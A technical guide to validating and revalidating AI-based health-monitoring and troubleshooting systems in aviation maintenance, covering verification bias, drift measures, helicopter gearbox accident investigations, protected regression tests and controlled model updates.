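*Guidance for the Certification and Continued Airworthiness of IVHM Functions for Aviation* (Rajamani, 2025) calls workshop teardown data the most direct way to check a health-monitoring system's analysis, and says that people introducing such systems often overlook the workshop. But teardown data cannot verify every prediction. If a system predicts that a bearing has 30 flight hours left and the operator removes it at once, nobody learns whether it would have failed after 30 hours or 300. The workshop can still measure how close the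 damage was to the permitted limit, and the operator can pay to have a sample of bearings run on a test rig until they fail.

Records of failures in service have the opposite problem. Suppose 100 bearings develop faults and the system flags 90 of them in time. Technicians remove those 90, and the other 10 fail in service. The failure records then contain only the 10 bearings that the system did not flag in time, so anyone who read only those records would conclude that the system never works.

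### Correcting for parts that nobody examined

Because workshops mainly open parts that triggered an alert, their findings exaggerate the detection rate, an error that medical statisticians call verification bias. An invented fleet of 1,000 components shows how large it can be:

| | With an alert | Without an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 100 | 900 |
| Opened by the workshop | 80 | 90 |
| Defective | 60 | 2 |
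| Estimated defective in the whole group | 60/80 × 100 = 75 | 2/90 × 900 = 20 |

The system detected 60 of the 62 confirmed faults, or 97%. But the workshop opened 80% of the parts with an alert and only 10% of the rest. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 75 faults with an alert and 20 without, so the corrected detection rate is 75/95, or 79%. The same correction lowers the false-alarm rate from 19% (20 of the 108 healthy parts that were opened) to 3% (an estimated 25 of the 905 healthy parts across the fleet).

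The correction assumes that, within each group, the parts the workshop opened are as likely to be defective as those it did not open. If the workshop chose parts at random, this would be true apart from chance differences. But the 90 parts without an alert may have reached the workshop because a technician heard a noise. A higher share of them would then be defective than of the other 810, and the estimate of 20 missed faults would be too high. If they were nearly new parts from an aircraft that the airline was selling, the estimate would probably be too low.

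Uncertainty about the parts with an alert has little effect on the estimated detection rate. If none of the 20 unopened parts with an alert were defective, the rate would be 75%, and if all of them were, it would be 80%. The two defective parts found without an alert affect the estimate much more. Even if the 90 parts were chosen at random, finding 2 defective is consistent with about 3 to 70 missed faults among all the parts without an alert, which puts the detection rate between about 50% and 96%. If the workshop opened 450 parts without an alert and found 10 defective, the estimate would still be 79%, but the range would narrow to about 70–85%.

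Few operators can afford to open hundreds of apparently healthy parts, but they can sample parts that come in for overhaul, as in the acceptance test. Those parts are older than average, so the operator should estimate the share of defective parts in each age group, then weight the results to match the fleet's age mix. A borescope inspection can replace stripping the part for faults that it finds reliably.

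### Why accident counts react too slowly

Managers often judge a safety system by whether serious failures become more frequent. Suppose a fleet normally has two serious failures a year and the operator investigates if there are six. If failures occur independently at an average of μ a year, the chance of exactly k in one year is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

If the monitoring system deteriorates and the average doubles to four failures a year, the chance of six or more in any one year is 21%. The alarm would therefore take nearly five years on average to trigger, and by then there would have been about nine extra failures.

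A lower alarm level catches more but also reacts more often to chance:

| Failures that trigger an investigation | Chance in a normal year (average 2) | Chance after a doubling (average 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 57% |
| 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 6 | 2% | 21% |

For serious failures, one investigation without a real cause every seven years seems acceptable, so the operator should probably set its alarm at four. It could also pool its data with similar operators. Ten of them would expect 20 failures a year in total, and with an alarm at 31 they would detect a doubling within the year about 94% of the time. But this works only if they define failures in the same way and the problem affects all of them, since a fault in one airline's data link would not show up in the total.

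Accidents are rarer still. An operator that expects one accident in ten years has a 37% chance of having none in that time. If the risk doubles, the chance of having none is still 14%, so a decade without an accident is weak evidence that the monitoring works.

### Signals that arrive earlier

How frequent does an event have to be before counting it becomes useful? With the same three-standard-deviation rule as in the override chart, the upper limit for independent events is μ + 3√μ. A doubling raises the average to 2μ. The new average lies above the limit only if

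2μ > μ + 3√μ, that is, μ > 9.

An operator therefore needs to count an event that normally happens at least nine times in each period. Many operators have that many removals in a month, but few have nine serious failures even in a year. Suppose an airline expects 12 unscheduled removals of monitored parts a month. The limit is about 22, and if the average doubles to 24, there is about a 60% chance that the first month's count will exceed the limit.

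Five measures can give this kind of early warning:

| Signal | How to measure it | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Late alerts | Share of confirmed faults with less than the required lead time | Harder flying; a new kind of damage |
| Repeat defects | Share of repairs followed by the same complaint within 20 flights | Poor repairs; faulty spare parts |
| No-fault-found removals | Share of completed workshop tests that do not confirm the alert | A change in the workshop's test |
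| Unscheduled removals without an alert | Number per 1,000 flight hours | A bad batch of parts; faults outside the scope |
| Data gaps | Share of flights without complete, usable data | Maintenance of the data link |

The share of late alerts can stay at zero while the system gets worse, so the operator should also plot each lead time. Suppose alerts on the last eight faulty bearings came 62, 57, 60, 48, 41, 36, 31 and 27 flight hours before the deadline, and the operator needs at least 25. All eight count as successes, but if the trend continues, the next alert will come too late.

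The no-fault-found rate should cover only removed parts that have workshop results. If an airline sent 30 parts to the workshop and has results for 10, of which 4 had no fault, the rate is 40%, not 13%. The rate may differ for the other 20 parts, because a workshop may finish simple cases first.

Data gaps reduce the chance of detecting a fault. If a system detects 90% of faults when it has usable data, but has no usable data in time for 15% of faults, it detects 76.5% of faults overall.

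A change in any of these measures is grounds for an investigation, which often has to start with the parts themselves. It does not prove that the model is at fault, because each measure can change for harmless reasons. The measures also depend on faults leaving some trace before they become dangerous, and two helicopter accidents in the North Sea region show that some faults leave very little.

### G-REDL: a warning that got lost

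On 1 April 2009, the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter broke up during a flight from a North Sea platform to Aberdeen. The main rotor separated, and everyone on board died. The AAIB's *Report on the Accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011) traces the failure to a fatigue crack in a planet gear, one of the gears that circle a central gear just below the rotor.

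The helicopter had a conventional HUMS and magnetic chip detectors, neither of which used AI. The vibration data available at the time contained no unusual trend for this part of the gearbox, but the HUMS had only a limited ability to detect damage to planet gear bearings.

On 24 March the HUMS recorded 667 warnings from the chip detector, but nobody investigated them because the ground station produced no alert. The AAIB notes that alerts do not appear on the station's summary screens if the HUMS data card has not been closed down correctly. The next day, 36 flying hours before the accident, engineers found a particle on the detector. It came from the gear that later failed, but they thought it was silver or cadmium plating.

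The engineers also saw a possible vibration trend on another gear and asked the manufacturer for help. In the calls and emails that followed, the manufacturer came to believe that the particles were from a different part of the gearbox and that the engineers had already completed the relevant maintenance task. As a result, nobody removed the planet gear module to look for more debris.

For each missed detection, an operator should record the step at which the warning was lost, or confirm that there was never a warning. An operator that recorded this accident only as "gearbox failure, no HUMS alert" might try to make the vibration analysis more sensitive, which would not have fixed the problems with the ground station, the identification of the particle or the communication with the manufacturer.

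The AAIB also found no formal requirement or process for providing strip reports on components removed because of HUMS alerts. It recommended that the UK CAA's guidance include a process for getting detailed reports to operators in good time. The CAA's own Super Puma trials had the same gap.

### LN-OJF: a crack without a warning

Seven years later, the same kind of gear failed in a related helicopter. On 29 April 2016, an EC 225, registration LN-OJF, was returning from a Norwegian oil platform when it lost its main rotor near the island of Turøy, killing all 13 people on board. Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident Near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) describes a fatigue crack that grew beneath the surface of a planet gear.

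This time, no monitoring system gave a warning. Maintenance staff had found no magnetic particles on the chip detectors since the gearbox was installed 260 flight hours earlier. According to the Accident Investigation Board Norway, the detectors were working and staff had followed the procedures. The HUMS data contained no rising trend either, because the system, as designed, could not detect fatigue fractures in these gears.

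The engineers who designed the protection had assumed that a damaged bearing surface would shed metal and that the detectors would catch it before the gear broke. But the chip detection system caught only 12% of the particles from this part of the gearbox. If each particle had an independent 12% chance of being caught, the system would catch at least one of 20 particles 92% of the time, but at least one of 5 only 47% of the time. Such a detector can therefore work well for faults that shed a lot of metal but poorly for a crack that sheds little. The certification rules required chip detectors but set no minimum for the share or size of particles they had to catch.

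The history of this failure shows how little operators could rely on earlier cases:

| Accident | Warning before the gear failed |
|---|---|
| SA 330J Puma, 1980 | Large quantities of metal debris over several weeks |
| G-REDL, 2009 | Chip warnings and one particle, found 36 flying hours before |
| LN-OJF, 2016 | None |

A detection rate calculated from cases like the 1980 accident would have been far too optimistic for LN-OJF. The G-REDL investigation had already raised the possibility that a crack could grow undetected below the surface. After the G-REDL accident, the manufacturer removed a ring of magnets that had kept debris away from some of the detectors, and inspections became stricter. The manufacturer and EASA considered these measures adequate.

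Overhaul staff rejected more than 90% of these planet gears before they reached their intended operating time, because of indentations, corrosion, pitting and other damage. This high rate was a reason to investigate. But the Accident Investigation Board Norway found that Airbus Helicopters had not systematically examined the rejected gears or cut open any scrapped ones to look for cracks. As a result, nobody knows whether some of them had the same hidden damage.

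Cutting open a few rejected gears might not have revealed such a crack. If one rejected gear in 200 had one, a random sample of 20 would have had about a 10% chance of including a cracked gear, and a sample of 200 about a 63% chance. Even so, a sample would have given the manufacturer some evidence about its assumption that damaged gears shed enough metal to be detected.

### G-CIMU: a bearing outside the system's scope

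In June 2022, maintenance staff at Norwich noticed a hole in a cover on the tail of an AW139 helicopter that had just returned from the North Sea. A bearing behind the cover, part of the mechanism that controls the tail rotor, had been destroyed. A similar bearing had failed in an AW169 in Leicester in 2018, killing all five people on board. The AAIB's *Leonardo AW139, G-CIMU* (2026) concludes that the helicopter would probably have lost tail rotor control if it had kept flying.

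The helicopter's HUMS had 17 vibration sensors and could monitor 60 components, but this bearing was not one of them. The operator had reviewed the data as usual and found no relevant alert. Under the FAA's definition, this would not be a reportable miss, because the system was not meant to identify the fault. An operator that records only misses within the system's scope would learn nothing from the event, so it should also list serious faults outside that scope and check whether existing data could have revealed them.

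The AAIB did such a check using pedal positions stored by the HUMS. One of the pilots had remarked that the pedals felt strange. As the bearing wore, the pilots would have needed a different pedal position for the same thrust. For each of nearly 900 flights, the investigators averaged the pedal position over the periods flown at 145 to 150 knots, if these added up to more than 100 seconds. The average was stable until about 7 June, some 15 flight hours before the discovery, and then shifted steadily. Four helicopters without bearing problems showed no such shift.

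The signal is promising, but it comes from a single failure, and the investigators knew what they were looking for. Four healthy helicopters are too few to estimate how often an alert based on pedal position would be false. A change in pedal rigging, for instance, might produce a similar signal. The AAIB therefore asked the manufacturer, Leonardo, to explore this kind of monitoring. It also recommended vibration monitoring of the bearing.

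The bearing was too badly damaged for investigators to tell why it had failed. Leonardo and EASA initially thought that pressing it out of its housing during an earlier inspection, and then refitting it, had caused the damage. But in a rig test, a force about 50% above the bearing's static limit load caused no visible damage. Bearings that operators had rejected earlier for rough movement or leaking grease might have provided better evidence, but operators normally threw these away. Investigators did obtain two rejected bearings from other AW139s. One had fatigue damage, most likely from debris, and the other had only minor wear.

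The AAIB therefore recommended that Leonardo examine a sample of AW139 bearings, including serviceable ones of various ages and those that operators had rejected. Sampling both groups would also help avoid verification bias. EASA had proposed a general programme for checking critical parts after removal, but withdrew it in 2023 after comments from industry. It later rejected a recommendation to require such a programme for critical parts already in service, because it considered the existing rules adequate.

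Italy's air accident investigation agency, which Leonardo and EASA advised, disagreed with parts of the report. In a letter that the AAIB appended, the agency argued that the AW139 fleet had flown about 4.7 million hours without an accident related to this bearing, and that the existing system for investigating suspect parts was efficient. A 2022 service bulletin already asks operators to return them. The agency added that operators had returned only a limited number of bearings despite Leonardo's request, and that those showed no deterioration.

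The flying hours are good evidence that accidents from this cause are rare, but they do not show how many bearings were close to failure. The bearings returned undamaged would be reassuring only if they resembled the ones operators discarded, and nobody knows whether they did. The AAIB has the stronger case on this point. The small number of returns reported in the letter is itself a reason for the sampling programme.

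### The US military's missing measures

Large organisations can also use predictive maintenance for years without collecting the data to judge it. The US Department of Defense issued its first policy on the subject in 2002. Twenty years later, the GAO found that the armed services had made limited progress until recently and still did not regularly replace parts based on forecasts. Officials gave examples of improvements, including accidents that predictive maintenance might have prevented on Apache helicopters and F/A-18 fighters, but acknowledged that these came from limited experience. The services generally lacked measures for evaluating the results. Prevented accidents are also hard to confirm, because removing a part early makes it impossible to see whether it would have caused one.

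The GAO made 16 recommendations. By its last updates, in January 2026, the services had implemented nine and seven were still open:

| Subject | Implemented | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Putting one body in charge | 4 | 0 |
| Implementation plans | 3 | 1 |
| Measures and goals | 1 | 3 |
| Monitoring and reporting of results | 1 | 3 |

The services have made more progress in assigning responsibility and writing plans than in measuring results. Only the Navy has carried out both recommendations on measurement. The Army expects to develop its measures in 2027. The Air Force had planned to finish its measures by December 2025 but had not sent the GAO an update by January 2026.

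The Navy now tracks figures such as maintenance hours per flight hour and average time between failures, and reports the results annually. These figures show whether maintenance as a whole is improving, but not whether the forecasts are right. If technicians replace many sound parts early, failures may become rarer even though most of the alerts are false. To check the forecasts, the Navy would also need workshop findings on the parts it removed and on a sample of those it left in place.

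## Which changes to the model, data or fleet require revalidation?

Acceptance test results apply only to the system version, fleet and conditions tested. An operator needs to revalidate when a change could make those results misleading. For example, a new type of bearing can make a model unreliable even if the model itself hasn't changed. A large software release may not require revalidation if it leaves the model's output unchanged.

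Operators learn of some changes in advance, through a supplier's notice or their own work orders, and can plan the tests before those changes take effect. They can detect unannounced changes only in their data.

### Announced changes

The supplier may retrain the model, change the alert level or update the software around the model. The operator's engineers may fit a different sensor. The fleet may gain a new engine variant or an aircraft from another airline, and a new route may expose aircraft to heat or dust that the test cases did not cover. For a troubleshooting assistant, a revised manual is also a change, because an answer that was correct under the old manual may now cite the wrong torque value.

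EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning lists four kinds of change that can affect an approved model: moving it to a new place, such as another airport; giving it a new task, such as detecting drones as well as aircraft; switching to a newer version of the training software; and running it on a different computer. An airline might overlook the last two because they don't change the aircraft. But EASA wants developers to assess differences between the computers used for training and for operation, including their mathematical libraries. A tiny difference in rounding can cause a reading just below the alert level to trigger an alert.

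The requirements for changing an alert level depend on whether the new level is stricter or looser. The FAA accepts that operators may set a stricter level than the manufacturer's to save repair costs, as in the brake example. An operator may relax a level that its approved maintenance programme relies on only if the system is certified for credit, and it must follow the FAA's separate guidance on reliability programmes. Operators should still test how a stricter level affects workload, since it will produce more alerts.

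An announcement helps only if it reaches the people responsible for the model. In Azzam and Harrison's Super Puma study, nobody had recorded the replacement of the data acquisition unit in the monitoring database, and Boeing cannot suppress obsolete valve alerts for an airline that does not report the modified valve. An operator could prevent many of these gaps by adding a question to its parts and modification paperwork that asks whether the part supplies data to a monitoring system or is monitored by one.

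### Changes that only the data reveal

Drift can affect the input data, the relation between the data and real faults, or both. Input drift is a change in P(x), how often each reading x occurs. A change in the relation is a change in P(y | x), the probability of a fault y given reading x.

If helicopters start carrying heavier loads, their gearboxes run hotter and the model's input drifts. The model may still perform well if its training data included hot gearboxes. If a manufacturer instead switches to a bearing steel that sheds less metal before it fails, the same oil reading indicates a higher probability of a fault. The model will underestimate that probability even though each reading resembles those in its training data.

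Retraining is not always the right fix. EASA distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing knowledge, which developers can reduce with suitable new data, from randomness such as sensor noise, which they cannot eliminate. A model trained without data from desert flights may improve when that data is added. If a worn sensor is making the readings noisy, the operator should replace the sensor, because a model retrained on noisy data may stop using a useful signal.

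One common measure of input drift is the population stability index (PSI), which originated in credit scoring. The operator divides the readings into ranges and compares the share in each range during a baseline period, pᵢ, with the current share, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The index is zero if the shares are the same and grows as they move apart. These invented figures show gearbox oil temperatures:

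| Oil temperature | Baseline share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70°C | 10% | 5% | 0.035 |
| 70–80°C | 40% | 25% | 0.071 |
| 80–90°C | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Above 90°C | 10% | 30% | 0.220 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.325 |

A common rule of thumb treats a value below 0.1 as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change, so 0.325 would prompt an investigation. The rule has no special basis in maintenance, and it doesn't account for random variation. With k ranges, a long baseline period and n independent current readings, the index averages about (k − 1)/n even if nothing has changed. For four ranges and 30 flights, that average is about 0.1.

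Seasonal changes also cause false alarms. If the baseline in the table comes from winter and the current data from July, the difference may be due only to warmer air. If the shares in the previous July were 6%, 26%, 40% and 28%, for example, the current month's PSI against that baseline would be below 0.01. Operators should therefore compare each month with the same month in earlier years, which requires at least a year of data.

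It is more worrying that some harmful changes barely affect the index. If the share of extreme vibration readings triples from 0.1% to 0.3%, the index rises by only 0.002, although those readings may come from a gearbox that is about to fail. The index is also calculated for one measurement at a time, so it can miss changes in how measurements relate to each other. If high oil temperatures used to occur under heavy load and now occur under light load, the separate distributions of temperature and load can stay the same even though the new combination indicates a fault.

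Even if every input check passes, the relation between the data and faults may have changed. In the earlier example, the system checks 10,000 components, finds 18 of the 20 faults and raises about 200 false alarms. If a new bearing material cuts detected faults to 12, total alerts fall from about 218 to 212. This 3% drop would be easy to overlook, but missed faults have risen from 2 to 8.

To find out whether a change has made detection worse, the operator needs ground truth, which often arrives late. Suppose a fleet has one fault a month and each strip report takes three months. Half a year after a change, the operator has results for about three faults. If the detection rate has dropped from 90% to 60%, there is a 22% chance that the system found all three. If the rate is still 90%, there is a 27% chance that the system missed at least one. Three results are therefore too few to show whether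 the rate has dropped, so the operator also has to watch for earlier signs such as shrinking lead times and repeat defects.

EASA wants applicants to define metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance, and to record the data needed to recognise a shift. It notes that checking whether inputs remain within the tested range can be fairly simple for tables of sensor values but much harder for images. A photograph of a turbine blade has millions of pixels, and a new lamp changes most of them even when the blade is the same. Developers may therefore need a separate model to check whether an image resembles the training images, and that model needs testing too.

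A drift alert should start an investigation, not automatic retraining. Engineers would start with quick checks of the sensors, the configuration database and the weather, and then inspect a few components. In its September conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask how data drift and declining performance are "detected and managed after deployment". An operator could answer with a list of drift alerts, their causes and what it did about each one.

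### How repairs distort the training data

A monitoring system changes its own future training data because technicians act on its alerts. Suppose a vibration pattern appears on 100 bearings a year, and 80 of them would fail within 100 flight hours if left in place. Technicians follow the alerts and replace 90 of the bearings. Of the other 10, 8 fail.

If a developer retrained the model on that year's records and labeled each bearing by whether it failed within 100 hours, 8 of 100 bearings with the pattern would be labeled as failures. The new model would put the risk at 8% instead of 80% and might stop raising alerts. Failures would then increase, even though the developer had followed a normal retraining procedure and used accurate records.

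The error is treating a bearing that technicians removed as one that survived. It should be recorded as having an unknown time to failure. Statisticians call such observations censored, and survival analysis can account for them. These methods usually assume that removal was unrelated to the bearing's condition, which is false when an alert prompted it. Using only the 10 bearings left in place gives the right answer here, 80%, but only because they had the same risk as the other 90. If technicians had left the bearings that looked healthiest, the estimate would be too low.

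Workshop findings are a better label. If the workshop found spalling in 72 of the 90 removed bearings, the developer can train the model to recognise spalling, whether or not the bearings had time to fail. The operator should also record whether an alert prompted each removal, and keep the records from before the system came into use. If the operator removes scheduled inspections after obtaining maintenance credit, it loses a source of findings that does not depend on the model, so it should continue to inspect some components that have no alerts.

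Successful monitoring can also look like drift. If technicians replace worn bearings earlier, high vibration readings become rarer and the stability index rises. Retraining on these data may give the model too few examples of advanced damage.

European rule-makers know about this feedback. An EASA presentation on its AI proposal reproduces a requirement to examine data for biases that could affect health and safety, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". In maintenance, a useful first check would be to ask the supplier how it labels a part that technicians removed because of an alert. If the label is "no failure", the supplier has the problem described above.

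### From an announced change to a list of tests

For maintenance credit, the FAA requires a change impact analysis covering changes to the monitored fleet that may affect the operator's authorisation or aircraft already approved for credit. Its circular doesn't say what the analysis should contain. Although the requirement refers to changes in the fleet, the analysis should also cover any retraining of the model on the supplier's own server, because the approval depends on the analysis methods specified in the manufacturer's documents.

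An operator could analyse each change in five steps:

1. Describe what will change, on which aircraft and when, and what will stay the same.
2. List the assumptions behind the acceptance evidence and mark those that the change could affect.
3. Choose the tests to repeat for each marked assumption, and set the pass criteria.
4. Find out whose approval is necessary.
5. Choose a safeguard for the period before the results arrive, and name the person who may lift it.

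For the second step, operators can use the questions EASA asks developers to consider before they reuse a trained model: whether the model does what the new use requires, whether the operating conditions match, whether its performance is sufficient, and whether the documentation is good enough for the required level of assurance. If nobody can tell which assumptions a change affects, the operator should repeat the whole acceptance test. A release note that lists only "performance improvements" doesn't provide that information, so the contract should require suppliers to describe each change and give enough notice to test it.

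Small losses can add up across updates, so the operator should compare each new version with both the version now in use and the one that passed the full acceptance test.

The table below applies these steps to common changes. The approval column is for a US operator whose system has maintenance credit. Without credit, the operator can often approve the change itself, but a change to equipment on the aircraft still needs the usual design approval.

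| Change | Assumption at risk | Tests to repeat | Approval to settle | Interim safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Faults it used to find still trigger alerts | All protected cases; side-by-side running | Manufacturer confirms that the design approval still applies | Old version stays in control |
| New alert level | Missed detections and false alarms stay within limits | Rescore stored outputs; estimate workload | Reliability-programme procedure if the level is relaxed | Keep the stricter level |
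| Software or server update | The same data produce the same output and display | Replay recordings; simulate an outage; check screens | Manufacturer's standards for ground computers | Keep the old installation ready |
| New type of sensor | Readings keep their meaning | Compare both sensors on one component; sensor-fault cases | Design approval for the modification | Manual task on modified aircraft |
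| New engine variant | Damage leaves the same traces | New healthy and faulty cases | Manufacturer's document must cover the fleet; notify the FAA | Manual inspection of the new variant |
| Transferred aircraft | Its history and configuration are known | Check data transfer, part numbers and baseline | Induction procedure, possibly with a bridging programme | Inspect before setting a baseline |
| New route or climate | Conditions lie within the tested range | Cases from similar conditions; data gaps; false alarms | Manufacturer's limits on use | Extra inspections at first |
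| Revised manual | Answers follow the current procedure | Questions on changed tasks; old-revision check | Operator's document control | Block the affected tasks |
| Language-model update | Answers remain correct and complete | Every protected question, several times | Depends on how far staff verify the answers | Old version, or manual search |
| Unexplained drift | Unknown | Sensors and configuration, then inspections | Depends on the cause | Restore inspections that credit replaced |

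The FAA expects operators to have a procedure for taking in a monitored aircraft from another operator. It says this may require a bridging programme to cover the transition between maintenance programmes. The procedure may need to be more complex if the previous operator was not authorised for health monitoring. Operators need to take particular care when transferring data and electronic records.

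Many models compare a component with its own history. If an aircraft joins the fleet without that history, the software may treat the first weeks of readings as normal. If a gearbox arrived with a damaged bearing, its baseline would include the damage, and the system would react only when the damage got much worse. An inspection on arrival takes some time but prevents this error.

### A new engine variant

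Suppose an airline with 40 aircraft buys six more with a newer variant of the same engine. A monitoring system warns of worn fuel pumps by looking for low fuel pressure. On the old variant, healthy pumps have an average pressure of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 2. The system raises an alert below 94, and a badly worn pump loses 8 units. (All these figures are invented.)

The new variant has a stronger pump, with a healthy average of 104. If readings follow a normal distribution and nobody changes the alert level, the result is:

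| | Old variant | New variant |
|---|---|---|
| Average pressure, healthy pump | 100 | 104 |
| Average pressure, worn pump | 92 | 96 |
| Chance of a false alarm per reading | 0.13% | Almost zero |
| Chance of an alert per reading, worn pump | 84% | 16% |

On the new aircraft, the system would miss most readings from worn pumps. It would also raise hardly any false alarms, so in the first months the airline might think it worked better there. An input-drift measure would show that the pressures had shifted, but not that the system was missing more of the worn pumps' readings.

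The airline can correct the baseline with healthy data from the six aircraft. With an average of 104, the equivalent alert level is 98, which restores the 84% chance of an alert if a worn pump still loses 8 units. But the new pump may fail differently. If it loses only 5 units before it becomes dangerous, its average reading at that point is 99, and the chance of an alert is 31% even with the corrected level. Healthy data cannot show how the new pump fails. The airline needs fault cases from the manufacturer, a test rig or other operators, because six new aircraft are unlikely to supply enough failures for years.

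The FAA wants a manufacturer's document to identify the fleet as having an approved monitoring system, so approval for the old variant covers the new one only if the document includes it. Using the system for credit on another fleet is a new intended use, so it would be prudent to give the FAA office the usual 90 days' notice. If the two pumps are interchangeable, the airline must also make sure that the software has the correct record of which pump is on which engine.

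Until the fault cases are available, technicians would continue to inspect the new pumps manually while the system runs on them in shadow operation. The evidence for the other 40 aircraft still holds as long as their model stays the same. If the supplier retrains one model for both variants, the airline has to repeat the tests for the old variant too, because the new data may have changed what the model classifies as normal.

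### A supplier's update to a language model

Suppose the supplier of a troubleshooting assistant announces that it will replace the underlying language model in 60 days but keep the manual library and screens the same. The airline cannot tell from general benchmarks whether the new model is better at this job, so it has each version answer 200 protected questions five times. A version gets a question right only if all five of its answers are right.

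| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 176 | 6 |
| Old version wrong | 14 | 4 |

The new version gets 190 cases right, compared with 182 for the old one. But a technician who reads the six new errors finds that two answers leave out the instruction to depressurise the hydraulic system. A missing warning fails an answer outright, so the airline would reject the update, despite the higher total, until the supplier had fixed the problem.

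The test has to include everything around the model, because a new model may react differently to the supplier's standing instructions, cite documents in a format that the checking software cannot read, or search the library with different words. It may also have new functions. For ready-made models, EASA wants developers to identify functions they do not need and prepare to deactivate them. If the new model can write work orders and the old one could not, the airline should block this function before running the first test question.

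Some suppliers change a hosted model without telling their customers. In its contract, the airline can ask for a fixed version and advance notice of changes. It can also ask the assistant the same 20 questions every morning. The wording of the answers will vary from day to day, so a program would compare the task numbers, torque values and warnings. If many differences suddenly appeared together, the airline would call the supplier. The 20 questions should not come from the protected set, because everyone involved will soon know them.

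The contract should also state how long the old version will remain available. Once the supplier shuts it down, the airline's only fallback is to have technicians search the manual without help. If that is too slow to keep flights on schedule, the airline should find out before the 60 days are over.

There is little regulatory guidance specific to this case. EASA's 2024 guidance mentions generative AI based on large language models, but its detailed objectives cover only other kinds of machine learning. EASA leaves further techniques to later issues of the guidance.

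### Version control and protected test cases

To repeat a test, the operator has to know exactly what was tested. EASA asks developers to apply configuration management throughout a model's life cycle, including version numbers, change control, problem reports and archiving. The same control covers the data sets and the tools that transformed them. The aim is reproducibility, so an engineer should be able to replay an old recording through the archived version and get the original alert.

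For an operator, a version includes the model, the alert level, the fleet database, the data-cleaning program and the display, because all five affect what a technician sees. If each has an old and a new release, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and the operator may have tested only two of them. The release record should therefore list the permitted combinations, and the software should not start with any other.

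A protected regression set contains cases that every new version has to pass, with answers that the supplier never sees. For the gearbox system, it would include the confirmed bearing faults, healthy gearboxes that once caused false alarms, and recordings with missing or wrong data. The operator adds each fault that the system misses in service, so that later versions are tested on it even if the staff who investigated it have left.

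Repeated use weakens the set, however. Suppose it has 50 independent faults and the pass mark is 45. A model with a true detection rate of 80% has a 4.8% chance of passing. If the supplier submits ten such versions, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.048)¹⁰ = 39%.

Successive versions usually resemble each other, so the real figure may be lower. But a supplier that learns which cases its model failed can adjust the model to those cases, which raises the score without any improvement on new faults.

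Operators can slow this process by limiting the number of attempts and telling the supplier only whether a version passed. But when a model misses a dangerous fault, the supplier needs the details to correct the model. The operator can then release that case for development and replace it with a new one. The operator can also reserve a second set for major decisions, such as an application for maintenance credit, so that at least some cases remain unused. Maintaining both sets requires a steady supply of confirmed faults.

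### Side-by-side running, rollback and manual inspection

A new version that passes the protected cases should next run in shadow operation, processing the same live data as the old version while the old version continues to guide maintenance. Suppose that in 10,000 checks the old version raises 218 alerts and the new one 190, with 170 in common. Engineers can concentrate on the 68 components flagged by only one version, 48 by the old and 20 by the new. If the new version has dropped 45 false alarms but also missed 3 real faults, the airline has to investigate those 3 before it switches.

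The comparison can understate the new version's performance. If the old version raises an alert at flight hour 30 and technicians remove the part, the new version cannot raise the alert it would have raised at hour 40. Counting this as a missed detection would be wrong if an alert at hour 40 would still have been early enough. The operator can only record that the new version had raised no alert by hour 30 and use past run-to-failure recordings to compare lead times. The comparison also does not reveal faults that both versions miss, so it does not replace inspections of components without an alert.

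If the new version causes trouble after the switch, the operator needs to roll back to the old one. This works only if the old version still accepts the current data format and parts list, so someone should practise the rollback before it is needed. After rolling back, the operator has to reassess alerts that the new version left open and run the old version over all data stored since the switch, because the new version may have missed faults that are still in the fleet.

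Sometimes no version is trustworthy, for instance because a new batch of sensors is defective. EASA names two possible safeguards, a traditional backup system that takes over and, where relevant, a way for users to switch off the AI function. For maintenance with credit, the backup is usually the manual inspection that the system replaced, and returning to it may be harder than expected.

Suppose an airline extended a component's inspection interval from 500 to 1,000 flight hours based on its monitoring data, and its 40 aircraft are now evenly spread between inspections. If the airline has to return to the old interval, about 20 aircraft are overdue at once. At two inspections a day, the last of them waits ten days. The airline should therefore agree in advance with its regulator on which aircraft to inspect first and which may not fly in the meantime. It also needs technicians who have recently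 done the inspection, and the tools and spare seals for opening the component.

### Locked, retrained or changed under a plan

A locked model stays the same until someone replaces it, so the operator knows what it tested and investigators can reproduce an alert years later. But parts, routes and sensors still change, so the old test evidence slowly becomes less relevant.

Periodic retraining keeps a model closer to the current fleet, but every new version can lose an ability the old one had. EASA told Halldale that it expects learning to happen offline, with updates introduced through controlled and documented change processes. This allows periodic retraining but doesn't settle how much new evidence each update requires. Retraining on a fixed schedule seems unwise where faults are rare. If a fleet has had two confirmed faults since the last training, a new version will have learned mostly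 from healthy components and from the maintenance the old version prompted. The operator could instead review the model every year and retrain it only if the review finds a reason to.

A regulator can also approve certain changes in advance. The best-developed example is the predetermined change control plan of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed the FDA to approve a plan for changes together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

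The FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, recommends that a plan have three parts. The right-hand column applies them to the invented gearbox system:

| Part of the plan | Content | Gearbox example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retraining at most once a year to reduce false alarms, with the same sensors and gearbox variants |
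| Modification protocol | Methods for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing updates, with acceptance criteria | Every critical fault in the protected set found; at most 2% false alarms; old version kept if either test fails |
| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Possible loss of sensitivity to rare faults, checked by side-by-side running |

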